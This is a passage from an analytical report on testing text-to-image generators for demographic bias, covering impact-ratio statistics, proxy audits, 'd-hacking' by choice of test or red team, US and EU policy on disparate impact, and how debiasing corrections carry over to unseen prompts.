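Testing many prompts also produces false alarms. If each of 50 prompts has a 5% chance of wrongly failing, 92% of audits will have at least one false failure. Pooling the results across prompts helps, but it only supports claims about the average across occupations. Suppose the benchmark share of Black workers averages 10% over 50 occupations, and the tester generates 100 pictures of each. A generator that matched the benchmark would produce about 500 pictures of Black people, give or take 42. It would almost never produce as few as 408, where the pooled ratio drops below 0.8.

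Comparing each group with the "most favoured group" can also mislead when a group is small. If a group with a benchmark share of 2% happens to appear in four pictures out of 100, its representation rate is 2.0. Every group that exactly matches its own benchmark then has a ratio of 0.5 and fails. Even with a generator that matched the benchmark perfectly, a group of that size would appear in four or more pictures about 14% of the time. Comparing each group with everyone else, as in the lawyer example, avoids this.

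The choice of benchmark can also reverse the result. Two Black lawyers in 100 give a ratio of 0.39 when the benchmark is the workforce, but 0.06 when it is equal shares of four racial groups. A debiased generator that met the equal-shares target exactly would draw 25 Black lawyers in 100. Against the workforce benchmark, Black lawyers would then have a representation rate of 5 and all other lawyers a rate of 0.79, so the generator would fail the test for underrepresenting the other lawyers, with a ratio of 0.16.

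### An audit with surnames, places and occupations

Mucher and colleagues adapted a different part of discrimination law. Courts often have no direct evidence of what a landlord or employer was thinking, so they look at proxies, neutral features that are correlated with race. The audit used three of them, each with its own prompt:

- "A person who works as a [occupation]"
- "A person from [geographic area]"
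- "A person with the last name [surname]"

The researchers filled each template with 50 examples, drawn from the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group was most strongly represented. They generated 100 pictures per prompt, or 15,000 per model, with three fast, cheap models: Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. After labelling the pictures by race, they compared the racial mix for each prompt with US Census Bureau figures for that job, place or name.

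Surnames and places are especially useful for testing debiasing because they don't specify a race, but their racial mix is documented. If a product added a random ethnicity to every prompt, "a person with the last name Kim" would produce obviously too few Asian people. Surnames and places also differ from the job titles researchers usually use to tune their debiasing methods.

The total variation distances from the census shares were:

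| Proxy | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Place | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surname | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Chance can't explain distances this large. A generator that exactly matched a mix of 60% white, 20% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 2% other people would have a distance of about 0.06 by chance with 100 pictures.

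The difference between Flux and Imagen is too small to matter. Mucher and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.309 to 0.320 for Flux, but the interval seems to leave out uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The distances for Flux had a standard deviation of 0.174 across prompts, which implies a margin of about ±0.028 for 150 randomly chosen prompts. The actual prompts came from jobs, places and names with a distinctive racial make-up rather than from a random sample, so 0.31 isn't an estimate for ordinary requests.

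All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen was the most extreme, with only 172 of its 15,000 pictures (1.1%) labelled Black. It came close to the census share only where that share was low, as for people named Chen or information systems managers. It fell short wherever the census share was above 5%, and the largest gaps were for surnames and places where Black people make up more than 40%. For "a person from Baltimore", it drew far too many white people.

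The other errors differed by model. Flux and Imagen generated too many white people, and Stable Diffusion often generated too few. Stable Diffusion also generated too many Asian people as CEOs and actors, but too few as nail technicians. Its greater distance from the census therefore doesn't mean that it over-represented white people more than the other models did. It also produced the widest range of skin tones.

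Results for surnames were uneven. For Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which suggest a national origin, every model came within 0.1 of the census racial mix. For Charles, a surname with a larger share of Black bearers, every model generated too few Black people. A model can also match the racial mix but produce faces that lack variety. Imagen got the mix for Kim nearly right, but its faces for that name were unusually alike, with a homogeneity gap of 0.237.

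These results can't show whether debiasing works, because the audit didn't compare any model with and without a correction. A low count of Black people could mean that the developer's correction failed on these prompts or that there wasn't one. Running the same 150 prompts on a model before and after debiasing would distinguish these explanations. It would also be a good test of whether debiasing carries over to prompts without job titles, since 100 of the prompts have none.

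### The legal case for proxies and its weak points

Mucher and colleagues chose proxies partly because they expect legal trouble for a public body, such as a school district, that required a generator to show certain shares of each race. They note that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing, which means adjusting numbers to mirror the surrounding population, "patently unconstitutional". A demographic quota for pictures could also be compelled speech, they argue, because it would force a company to express a message it didn't choose.

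Claims based on proxies have fared better in court. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of national-origin discrimination at work. A bank that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods can be liable under housing law, and judges have looked closely at oddly shaped voting districts that separate mostly minority neighbourhoods from others. None of these examples involves occupation, the proxy that image researchers use most, so the legal support for using it looks weaker than the support for using names and places.

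The audit still classifies every generated face by race, but Mucher and colleagues argue that courts object to sorting people to hand out benefits or burdens, and have accepted classification for investigation. In fair-housing tests, for instance, organisations send matched applicants of different races to the same landlord. On compelled speech, they contrast two cases about online platforms. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, an appeals court objected to a California law that made companies judge whether their own content might harm children. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, a judge declined to block a requirement to describe how algorithms select content. An audit that only reports measurements resembles the second case.

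This is a reasonable defence of measuring and publishing, but it is less convincing once a buyer acts on the result. If a school district rejects every generator with a distance above 0.3, the developer has to move the racial shares in its images towards the census to win the contract, which looks much like the balancing the proxies were supposed to avoid. Mucher and colleagues set no pass mark and leave the definition of fairness to the institution, so the hardest legal question arises when someone uses the audit to make a decision.

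Census shares are also an imperfect benchmark because they describe the United States, while the models serve users everywhere. Stable Diffusion's heavily Asian output would look less disproportionate if compared with the world's population. The surname figures date from the 2010 census. The share for Hispanic people is less reliable than the rest because labellers often confuse them with white people.

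Shares that match real-world demographics can also repeat past exclusion, and Mucher and colleagues say they don't recommend demographic accuracy as the goal. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, criticizes researchers for seldom explaining why equal or real-world shares would be fair, and criticizes some for presenting any reduction in a gap as fairness achieved. The survey accepts measurement without a pass mark for exploratory work, but calls for one whenever someone claims that a model is fair enough to approve.

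### When a system passes the test and still discriminates

A developer who can choose the test can often find one that the product passes. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, whether or not it is done on purpose. They demonstrate it in four experiments, three with language models and one with an image generator.

The first experiment measures a quality score separately from the decision that the law regulates. The researchers created 250 résumés for social workers and gave each one four names, one typical of each of four groups: white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Five small language models then summarised the résumés. Every model's scores were almost equal across the groups, differing by no more than 0.02 on ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a summary matches a reference text. Llama-2-7B had the best average score, so a company might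 well have picked it.

A larger language model then acted as the hiring manager, reading only the summaries. It invited white candidates about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones when the summaries came from Llama-2-7B, although the underlying résumés were identical. The largest gap was under two points when the summaries came from Gemma-2-2B. Gemma also did better on measures closer to the decision, such as the tone and length of a summary and how often it contained words like "compassionate" or "reliable". Gemma might have been the less discriminatory alternative in legal terms, but the ROUGE scores did not show this.

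With two independent groups of 250 candidates, a five-point gap would be well within the margin of error, though using the same résumés for every group makes the comparison more precise. The gap also might not break the four-fifths rule. In a follow-up run, the best-off group had an interview rate of 38.4%. If the top rate was similar here, the impact ratio would be about 0.86. Zollo and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as an estimate of real hiring.

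The second experiment tested red teaming. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile question templates, and four chatbots answered the versions about women. A program counted an attack as successful if any sentence in the answer exceeded a toxicity threshold. Llama3-8B was clearly the worst of the four chatbots when all seven attackers were combined, but it looked like the best when Mistral-7B was the only attacker. A developer could have chosen Mistral-7B for ordinary reasons and reported the wrong ranking in good faith.

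The same risk exists for image generators, since someone has to write the difficult prompts. If one red team focuses on occupations and another on historical scenes, they may disagree about which product is fairest. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several red teams and publishing the prompts and code. Publishing the prompts weakens repeated tests, though, because developers can tune on them.

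In the third experiment, the chatbot Gemma-2-9B did better than Gemma-2-2B on single hostile questions, but worse when the hostile question followed several harmless exchanges about maths or health. Many people now ask for pictures in a chat and revise them over several turns, so testing image generators with isolated prompts could miss similar failures.

In the image experiment, Zollo and colleagues varied the guidance value, the number *w* that controls how strongly a diffusion model follows the prompt. They asked Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women, raised the value from 3 to 13, and used a classifier to rate how sexualised each picture looked. At 3, the four groups had similar ratings. From 7 upwards, the ratings for Latina women were far higher than the others, which barely changed. Users of open models can set this value themselves, so a developer's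 test at one value doesn't show how the model will behave at the values they choose. Counting how many pictures showed the requested group would not have revealed the problem, because every picture could match its prompt while those of one group were far more sexualised.

### US policy since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an order that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give its enforcement low priority, and the Attorney General must look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose it. The stated reason is a stronger form of the racial-balancing objection than the one Mucher and colleagues discuss. According to the order, the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits.

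An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits remain possible. But the Justice Department went further in December 2025 with a rule that effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*). On 9 June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion attacking how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had applied the doctrine. The office called the traditional reading "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (Washington Times, 2026). Former EEOC leaders objected that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC rescinds 40-year-old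 guidance*).

Federal agencies are also moving away from the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines were still in the federal code after the June opinion, according to Mondaq, but the federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. A tester can still use 0.8 as a convenient threshold, but shouldn't present it as a settled federal standard.

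Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* describes xAI's compelled-speech objection, which is that the law would force it to change the output of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the suit in April 2026, arguing that the law violates equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports the department's view that this distorts model outputs and "compels discrimination".

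A separate line of policy concerns government purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order of 23 July published in the Federal Register, opens with the Gemini incident without naming Google. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among objectionable practices. However, its binding rules cover only federal purchases of large language models, defined as models that answer in natural language. Those models must put historical accuracy first, and their developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the condition on judgements by disclosing its system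 prompt or similar documents. A hidden step that adds race words to prompts would therefore seem riskier than an openly documented one.

The White House budget office (OMB) extended this somewhat in December 2025. Under its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies that buy image tools must use the guidance to shape their documentation requirements "where practicable". For language models, vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for system prompts, red-teaming information, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo sets no measure or pass mark for who should appear in pictures, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

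A contract clause that the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, proposed in June 2026 would partly answer that criticism. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that contractors would have to "ensure" that their models follow the unbiased-AI principles, where an earlier draft required only commercial efforts. The government could run automated tests without warning, and would reveal its benchmarks only if it took action over a biased result. A vendor can't easily tune a product on prompts it has never seen, so secret tests would measure carry-over better than a published list. But the clause covers only language models, and a vendor couldn't check beforehand whether the answers the government counted as correct were sensible.

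Disparate-impact reasoning in US policy is mostly about groups that appear too rarely in images from neutral prompts, and federal support for it is shrinking. The US procurement rules are mostly about the opposite error, corrections that alter historical figures or make a generator refuse requests for one group. A test that reports these errors separately will stay useful whichever one a regulator or buyer cares about.

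### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates systems partly by their use. A generative model used to score borrowers or screen job applicants would fall under the rules for high-risk systems, which include measures against bias in training data. Generating ordinary images isn't a high-risk use, so an image generator is more likely to come under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which require technical documentation.

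The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so these rules are more likely to cover a large multimodal model that can generate images than a stand-alone image generator. Zollo and colleagues object that the Act requires adversarial testing without specifying how, which leaves the choice of red team to the developer. The Act also sets no target for who should appear in a picture, so a European tester has to choose and defend a benchmark, as an American one does.

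## Testing on prompts left out of tuning

Suppose a developer tunes a correction on job titles in one fixed sentence. A new job title in that sentence and a request in Turkish for two friends at a wedding are both held-out prompts, but success with the new job title is much weaker evidence about what users will get than success with the Turkish request. A tester should therefore sort held-out prompts by their distance from the tuning set and report the results for each distance separately.

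### Changing one thing at a time

For their main tuning set, Shen and colleagues used the sentence "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". Starting from there, a tester could make these changes:

| Change | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| New occupation | "a photo of the face of a cardiologist, a person" | The correction reaches jobs outside the tuning list |
| New sentence | "a photo of a cardiologist" | It doesn't depend on the exact wording |
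| Natural caption | "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." | It works alongside a style or an activity |
| Added object or setting | "an assistant wearing a pink hat" | It holds when other words have associations of their own |
| Several people | "A photo of the faces of two cardiologists, two people" | It reaches more than one face in a picture |
| Another language | "bir doktorun fotoğrafı" (Turkish for "a photo of a doctor") | It doesn't depend on English |

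The order is only a guess at difficulty, and the results don't always follow it.

At each distance, the tester should run the same prompts on the generator without the correction, because the original skew varies from one kind of prompt to another. A useful summary is

share of skew removed = (skew before − skew after) / skew before

If one kind of prompt starts with a gender gap of 0.80 and ends at 0.40, and another starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.20, the correction removed half the skew in both cases. Comparing only the final gaps would make the correction look twice as effective on the second kind.

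The tester also needs results for the tuning prompts, for comparison. *LightFair*, for example, left an average gender gap of 0.30 on the six occupations used to tune it. A gap of 0.30 on a seventh occupation would show that the correction is weak, but not that it fails to carry over to new prompts.

### New occupations in the same sentence

Shen and colleagues tested 50 occupations that were not among the 1,000 in their tuning set. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. The highest possible score falls as the number of groups rises, from 1 for two genders to 0.5 for their four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race.

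| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Race | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84–16, and 0.16 to a split of 58–42. A race score of 0.42 would result if one group made up 88% of the people and the other three shared the rest equally. At 0.09, the largest group would make up about 39%. With 160 pictures per prompt, the number used for the combined score, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.06 for gender and 0.04 for race by chance. The version tuned for both attributes therefore came fairly close to its target on jobs left out of tuning.

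The other two tuned versions show that a correction for one attribute doesn't carry over to another. Tuning for race alone left the gender gap slightly wider than before. The share of people who looked about 40 or older fell from 20.2% to 14.7% when tuning covered gender and race but not age. It rose to 24.8% only after age was added to the tuning with a target of 25%. A test should include at least one attribute that the developer didn't tune, or side effects like these will go unnoticed.

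Single examples from the study are harder to interpret. For "cardiologist", the combined score fell from 0.19 to 0.06, but all of the improvement was in race, where the score fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The original model already drew equal numbers of men and women, while the tuned one had a gender gap of 0.10. In 160 pictures, that would be 88 people of one gender and 72 of the other, and a balanced generator would produce a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time.

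For "senator", the combined score fell only from 0.24 to 0.15. However, all six senator scores are identical to those for a caption about a bartender, which suggests a copying error. The scores probably belong to the bartender, because the race score after tuning is 0.33, which is typical of the captions, while the other example occupations ended between 0.06 and 0.11.

A tuning set of 1,000 occupations probably includes jobs similar to most of those in the test, which may be why the correction carried over so well. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which changes how strongly particular words pull a picture towards a gender or race, used a much shorter list and did worse. Vardhana and colleagues reproduce results from UCE's own paper that show gender gaps of only 0.06 to 0.20 for librarians, teachers, analysts and doctors. But when Shen and colleagues tuned UCE for gender on the 37 occupations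 from that paper and tested it on their 50 others, the average gap fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. In a comparison by Kim and colleagues on six occupations, the gender gap was slightly wider with UCE than without it (0.78 against 0.73). These results are far worse than UCE's own figures would lead a reader to expect, but the wording also differed between the tests, so the length of the list may not explain the whole difference.

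SelfDebias, the method by Vardhana and colleagues, had less to go on. It took its clusters of similar pictures from a single prompt, "a photo of a person", and then applied them to four occupations:

| Occupation | Gender gap without correction | With SelfDebias |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.22 |

These are measured counts on occupations left out of tuning, and the reductions are large. But four jobs are a small sample, and "a photo of a doctor" is very close to the tuning prompt. The figures without correction also seem to come from the earlier UCE paper rather than a new run. The occupation test covered only gender, and race was harder to correct even on ordinary faces, where the distance from equal shares fell from 0.317 to 0.015 for gender but only from 0.387 to 0.237 for race.

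Kim and colleagues show pictures from their CLIP-guided method for six new occupations, including hairdressers, lawyers and pilots, but give no counts. Selected pictures can show that the method is able to produce a male hairdresser, but not how often it does.

### A new sentence

Kim and colleagues measured how well the correction worked on a new sentence. They replaced "Photo portrait of a {profession}, a person" with "a photo of a {profession}" and kept the same six jobs. The correction held up just as well, with an average gender gap of 0.19 and a race score of 0.14, compared with 0.26 and 0.15 for the original sentence.

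It is less clear how much skew the correction removed. The paper gives uncorrected scores of 0.73 for gender and 0.54 for race, and labels them as results from Stable Diffusion 2.1. But every figure in those rows, including the measures of picture quality, matches the paper's results for version 1.5 with the original sentence. The uncorrected scores may therefore come from a different model and a different sentence. This doesn't affect the low corrected scores, which are what one would expect from a method that sets half of each batch to be men and half women, whatever the prompt.

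Another method was much more sensitive to wording. DebiasVL removes gender directions from the prompt's embedding, much as FairImagen does. Shen and colleagues set it up with their 1,000 occupations and measured the gender gap on their 50 test occupations:

| Stable Diffusion version | Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | "A photo of a {occupation}." | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person" | 0.67 | 0.98 |
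| 2.1 | "A photo of a {occupation}." | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 2.1 | "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person" | 0.67 | 0.49 |

With version 1.5, the correction was useful with the shorter sentence, but with the longer one it gave almost every occupation a single gender. With version 2.1, only the longer sentence worked. The researchers seem to have used each sentence for both set-up and testing, so this isn't quite a test of unseen wording, but it shows that a result for one sentence and one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

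### Natural captions

Shen and colleagues also tested 40 captions about people at work from a web dataset, such as "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint julep". They had tuned the model for both gender and race using only the fixed sentence. On these captions, the gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the race score from 0.39 to 0.30. The tuning removed about half of the gender skew but less than a quarter of the race skew, compared with more than three quarters of each on the fixed sentence.

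An average race score of 0.30 could still mean that one group made up 70% of the people. For "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", the gender gap fell from 0.84 to 0.03, but the race score fell only from 0.45 to 0.32. A test that measured only gender would have missed the remaining racial imbalance. Gender results also varied a lot between prompts. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", the gap fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

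The score counts every departure from equal shares as bias, but some of the remaining skew may be appropriate. One caption describes a "fashionable young model in elegant dress", which most people would read as a request for a woman. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because five of the 40 captions describe a fashion model and another five describe a wedding photographer.

The obvious remedy is to put captions into the tuning set. In a later experiment, Shen and colleagues tuned the model on a mix of four kinds of prompt and tested it on new prompts of each kind:

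| Test prompts | Gender, before and after | Race, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 occupations | 0.67, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.10 |
| 50 sports | 0.56, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.11 |
| 19 captions with a style or setting | 0.41, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.19 |
| 10 descriptions of people | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.36, 0.13 |

This time the race score on captions fell by about half, so tuning on 150 captions seems to have helped. The comparison is loose, because the earlier test used 40 captions and this one used 19. The gender gap on captions ended at about the same level as before, and on plain occupations it was somewhat wider than after tuning on occupations alone (0.23 against 0.16).

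Sports prompts ended with the widest gender gap of the four prompt types, even though the tuning set contained 250 of them. This is possibly because the training signal comes from detected faces, and people playing sport are often too far away or facing the wrong way for a face to be detected. Tuning on the mix of prompts also produced more faces that blended male and female features, which makes the gender counts less reliable.

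### Prompts that test whether pictures stay intact

Papers on debiasing often include a check on general prompts, which readers can mistake for a test of whether debiasing carries over to other prompts. Shen and colleagues drew 19 random prompts from DiffusionDB, the public log of Stable Diffusion requests, and generated six pictures per prompt with both the original and the tuned model. Both models started from the same noise, so that each pair would show what the tuning had changed. Most pairs looked very similar. The tuned model could still draw a dinosaur in New York and a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa. Some faces and cartoons looked less smooth, and the rapper Snoop Dogg became harder to recognise. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these are the lead author's impressions.

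This was a reasonable check for damage, but it couldn't have revealed much about who appears in the images. Five of the 19 prompts name a celebrity, about half don't ask for a human, and nearly all the others state a gender, such as "a dwarf man". *LightFair* has a similar check with 16 general prompts. A correction that had no effect outside its tuning set would pass such a check perfectly.

One prompt, "A beautiful painting of woman by Mandy Jurgens", did leave race open. The researchers generated 36 pictures from it with each model. The tuned model still drew only women, as it should. It drew more Asian women than the original model, but no more Black or Indian women. Shen and colleagues call for tuning on a wider range of prompts because of this result, but the captions about people at work support that conclusion better.

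A useful test on real requests would check for unwanted changes separately from balance across gender and race. To find unwanted changes, the tester would use prompts that involve no people or that name a person, and compare pictures made from the same starting noise with and without debiasing. To measure balance, the tester would use prompts that leave gender or race open and count the people in each group over many pictures.

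### Objects that change the skew

Prompts often mention clothes or belongings, which have gender associations of their own. Li, Chang and Chen (2026), in *How Bias Binds*, use the example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They measured how close each word's embedding is to average embeddings for men and women. "Pink" was closer to the average for women, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to the average for men.

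To describe how much the added words matter, they define a bias adherence score. Each word gets a weight for each gender:

weight = exp((similarity to the occupation + similarity to the gender) / τ)

The setting τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Then

context share = total weight of the added words / total weight of the added words and the occupation

bias adherence score = the larger of |0.5 − context share| for men and women

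A score of 0 means that the added words and the occupation have equal weight, but the pictures can still be unbalanced. If "assistant" and "pink" both leaned strongly towards women and had equal weights, the score would be 0 although nearly every picture might show a woman. The score is useful for setting the starting point of the researchers' own correction method, but a tester still has to count the people in the pictures.

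For the experiment, Li and colleagues used 36 occupations with known gender skews, with and without added objects, and 200 pictures per occupation. They compared the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three existing methods (SelfDisc, DGDebias and FairQueue) and their own, called CBC. CBC removes the gender component from the embeddings of the added words, then puts some of it back during generation in whichever direction the picture needs. The table gives averages for gender skew, where 0 is balanced, and for how well the picture matched the prompt according to a vision-language model, where 1 is best:

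| Method | Skew, plain prompt | Skew, with object | Match, plain prompt | Match, with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| CBC | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The paper concludes that existing methods fail because they overlook such combinations, but the averages don't support this very well. SelfDisc and DGDebias did almost as badly on the plain prompts, so the objects can't be the main reason for their failure. FairQueue kept the genders balanced on both kinds of prompt, and its pictures matched the prompt better when the prompt included an object.

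The results for single occupations are better evidence. DGDebias nearly balanced CEOs on the plain prompt, with a skew of 0.04, but the skew rose to 0.61 when the prompts included objects. With SelfDisc, the skew for mechanics rose from 0.09 to 0.42. Objects can also reduce skew. Without any correction, adding them lowered it from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics. These opposite effects can leave the overall average unchanged, so a tester should compare each occupation with and without the object before averaging.

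CBC did well, but its result needs confirmation with another labeller, because the method relies on CLIP's average embeddings for men and women and a CLIP model also labelled the finished pictures. Li and colleagues treat an even split of men and women as correct for an assistant in a pink hat, but another tester could argue that the hat is a hint about gender.

### Settings that don't match the job

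An unrelated setting might weaken a stereotype because the person's occupation matters less there. A generator might, for example, draw a wider range of people for a nurse shopping in a supermarket. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,656 prompts covering 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a related place or activity, and some added an unrelated one, such as a park or a kitchen. Four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) drew ten pictures per prompt, 66,240 in total. A vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled 30 features of each picture, from gender and clothing to camera angle.

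For all four generators, 99% of the nurses were women. That figure pools the three kinds of prompt, but the share of women differed between them by only 1.7 to 5 points, so it must have been about 94% or more even for the least skewed kind. Mechanics were men in 94% to 100% of pictures, and dancers were women in 98% to 100%. Kolli and colleagues picked these jobs to illustrate persistent associations, so the three don't represent all 92 jobs.

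The researchers didn't apply any debiasing to the four generators, so the study shows how strong the original skew is, not that a correction failed. If a correction works on "a photo of a nurse" but not on "a nurse buying vegetables", nearly every picture from the second prompt will still show a woman, because the supermarket setting doesn't weaken the stereotype. The same 1,656 prompts would make a good held-out test for a model before and after debiasing.

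The study's main result is that unrelated settings increase the concentration of features. Concentration is 1 minus the normalised entropy, so it is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when every picture has the same label. With all occupations pooled, average concentration rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one. But when Kolli and colleagues calculated concentration for each occupation and then averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

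A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose there are only two clothing labels, uniform and casual, and two occupations with equal numbers of pictures:

| | Nurses in uniform | Novelists in uniform | Pooled concentration | Average per occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.53 |
| In a park | 20% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Without a setting, each occupation has its own typical clothes, and the pool contains equal amounts of both kinds. In the park, everyone dresses alike, so the pool becomes more concentrated although neither occupation does. Kolli and colleagues give the same explanation, that unrelated settings pull different occupations towards a shared default. The figure per occupation is the relevant one for a tester interested in stereotypes about particular jobs. It fell slightly, going from 0.757 to 0.721 for features of people.

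The study also reports that 93.3% of the pairings of an occupation with a label were "invariant" when the wording, place or activity changed, but this figure mostly reflects how little the test could detect. A pairing counted as invariant if a statistical test found no significant difference. The average label appeared in only 1.2% of pictures, or about 0.12 pictures in a batch of ten, so a label could become several times more common under a new wording and the test would rarely detect it. Labels for camera features were much more common, averaging 23.5%, and only 64.9% of those pairings counted as invariant.

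GPT-5-mini's labels are also more reliable for gender than for skin tone. When the prompt stated a gender, the label matched it at least 99% of the time for every generator. When the prompt stated a skin tone, the label matched it only 50% of the time for FLUX.1 and about 73% of the time for the two Stable Diffusion models. The findings on gender are therefore much firmer than any conclusion about race would be.

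### Several people in one picture

Shen and colleagues changed their sentence to "A photo of the faces of two {occupation}, two people", with a matching version for three. Tuning had used only the largest face in each picture, so it wasn't obvious that the others would change too. These are the results when all faces count, next to those for single people:

| Test prompts | Gender, before and after | Removed | Race, before and after | Removed |
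|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, fixed sentence | 0.67, 0.16 | 76% | 0.42, 0.09 | 79% |
| Two people | 0.43, 0.18 | 58% | 0.45, 0.15 | 67% |
| Three people | 0.42, 0.16 | 62% | 0.44, 0.19 | 57% |
| One or more people, natural captions | 0.60, 0.32 | 47% | 0.39, 0.30 | 23% |

The correction carried over better to prompts with more people than to natural captions, perhaps because the group prompts keep the tuning prompts' plain style and emphasis on faces. The remaining gender gap was wider for the largest face than for all faces together (0.26 compared with 0.18 for two people). Chance explains part of this difference, because there are fewer largest faces to count, but probably not all of it. The person in the foreground may also have stayed more stereotyped than the one behind.

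The study doesn't report how many pictures included both men and women, so a fairly even count of faces could still come from all-male and all-female pictures. It also uses the same job for everyone in the picture. With a two-job prompt such as "a CEO and an assistant", the generator could draw one man and one woman every time but always make the man the CEO. Counting faces or checking that each picture is mixed would miss this. To catch it, the tester has to record which person has which job, and swap the order of the jobs in half the prompts in case the generator simply makes the first person named a man.

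### Other languages

Shen, Kim, Vardhana and Li, each with colleagues, tested their corrections on English prompts. Kolli and colleagues also describe their benchmark as English-language and mostly Western. These studies give little basis for claiming that any of the corrections works in another language, and the designs of the methods suggest that results would differ between them. A rule that looks for English job titles will miss those in other languages. An add-on to a text encoder was trained on English sentences, so its effect on other languages is hard to predict. A language model that rewrites prompts is more likely to work, because it can recognise a request for a doctor in many languages.

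Translating a prompt can change which output is correct, as well as how difficult the prompt is. German has separate words for a male doctor ("Arzt") and a female one ("Ärztin"), so a neutral English prompt may become one that at least hints at gender. Turkish uses "doktor" for both. A tester who wants to know whether a correction carries over to other languages should start with ones like Turkish, where the prompt stays neutral, and test gendered nouns separately, against their own declared target.

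The comparison with the uncorrected generator is especially important here, because the generator may work poorly in some languages. If it doesn't recognise the word for "doctor", it may draw random people, who could easily be more varied than its usual doctors. The tester should check that the pictures show the requested job before counting who appears in them.

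## Searching for prompts that bring the skew back

Suppose a debiased generator draws only men for one prompt in 2,000. A random sample of 300 prompts has an 86% chance of missing all such prompts, and a tester would need about 6,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding one. A directed search can find one with fewer prompts because it uses the results so far to decide what to try next. However, it supports only the worst-case claim that bad prompts exist, not a claim about the generator's average behavior.

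A search like this needs a graded score that measures how close each prompt comes to bringing the skew back. The share of generated images that show one group provides that score. A prompt that yields 70% men is a better starting point than one that yields 50%.

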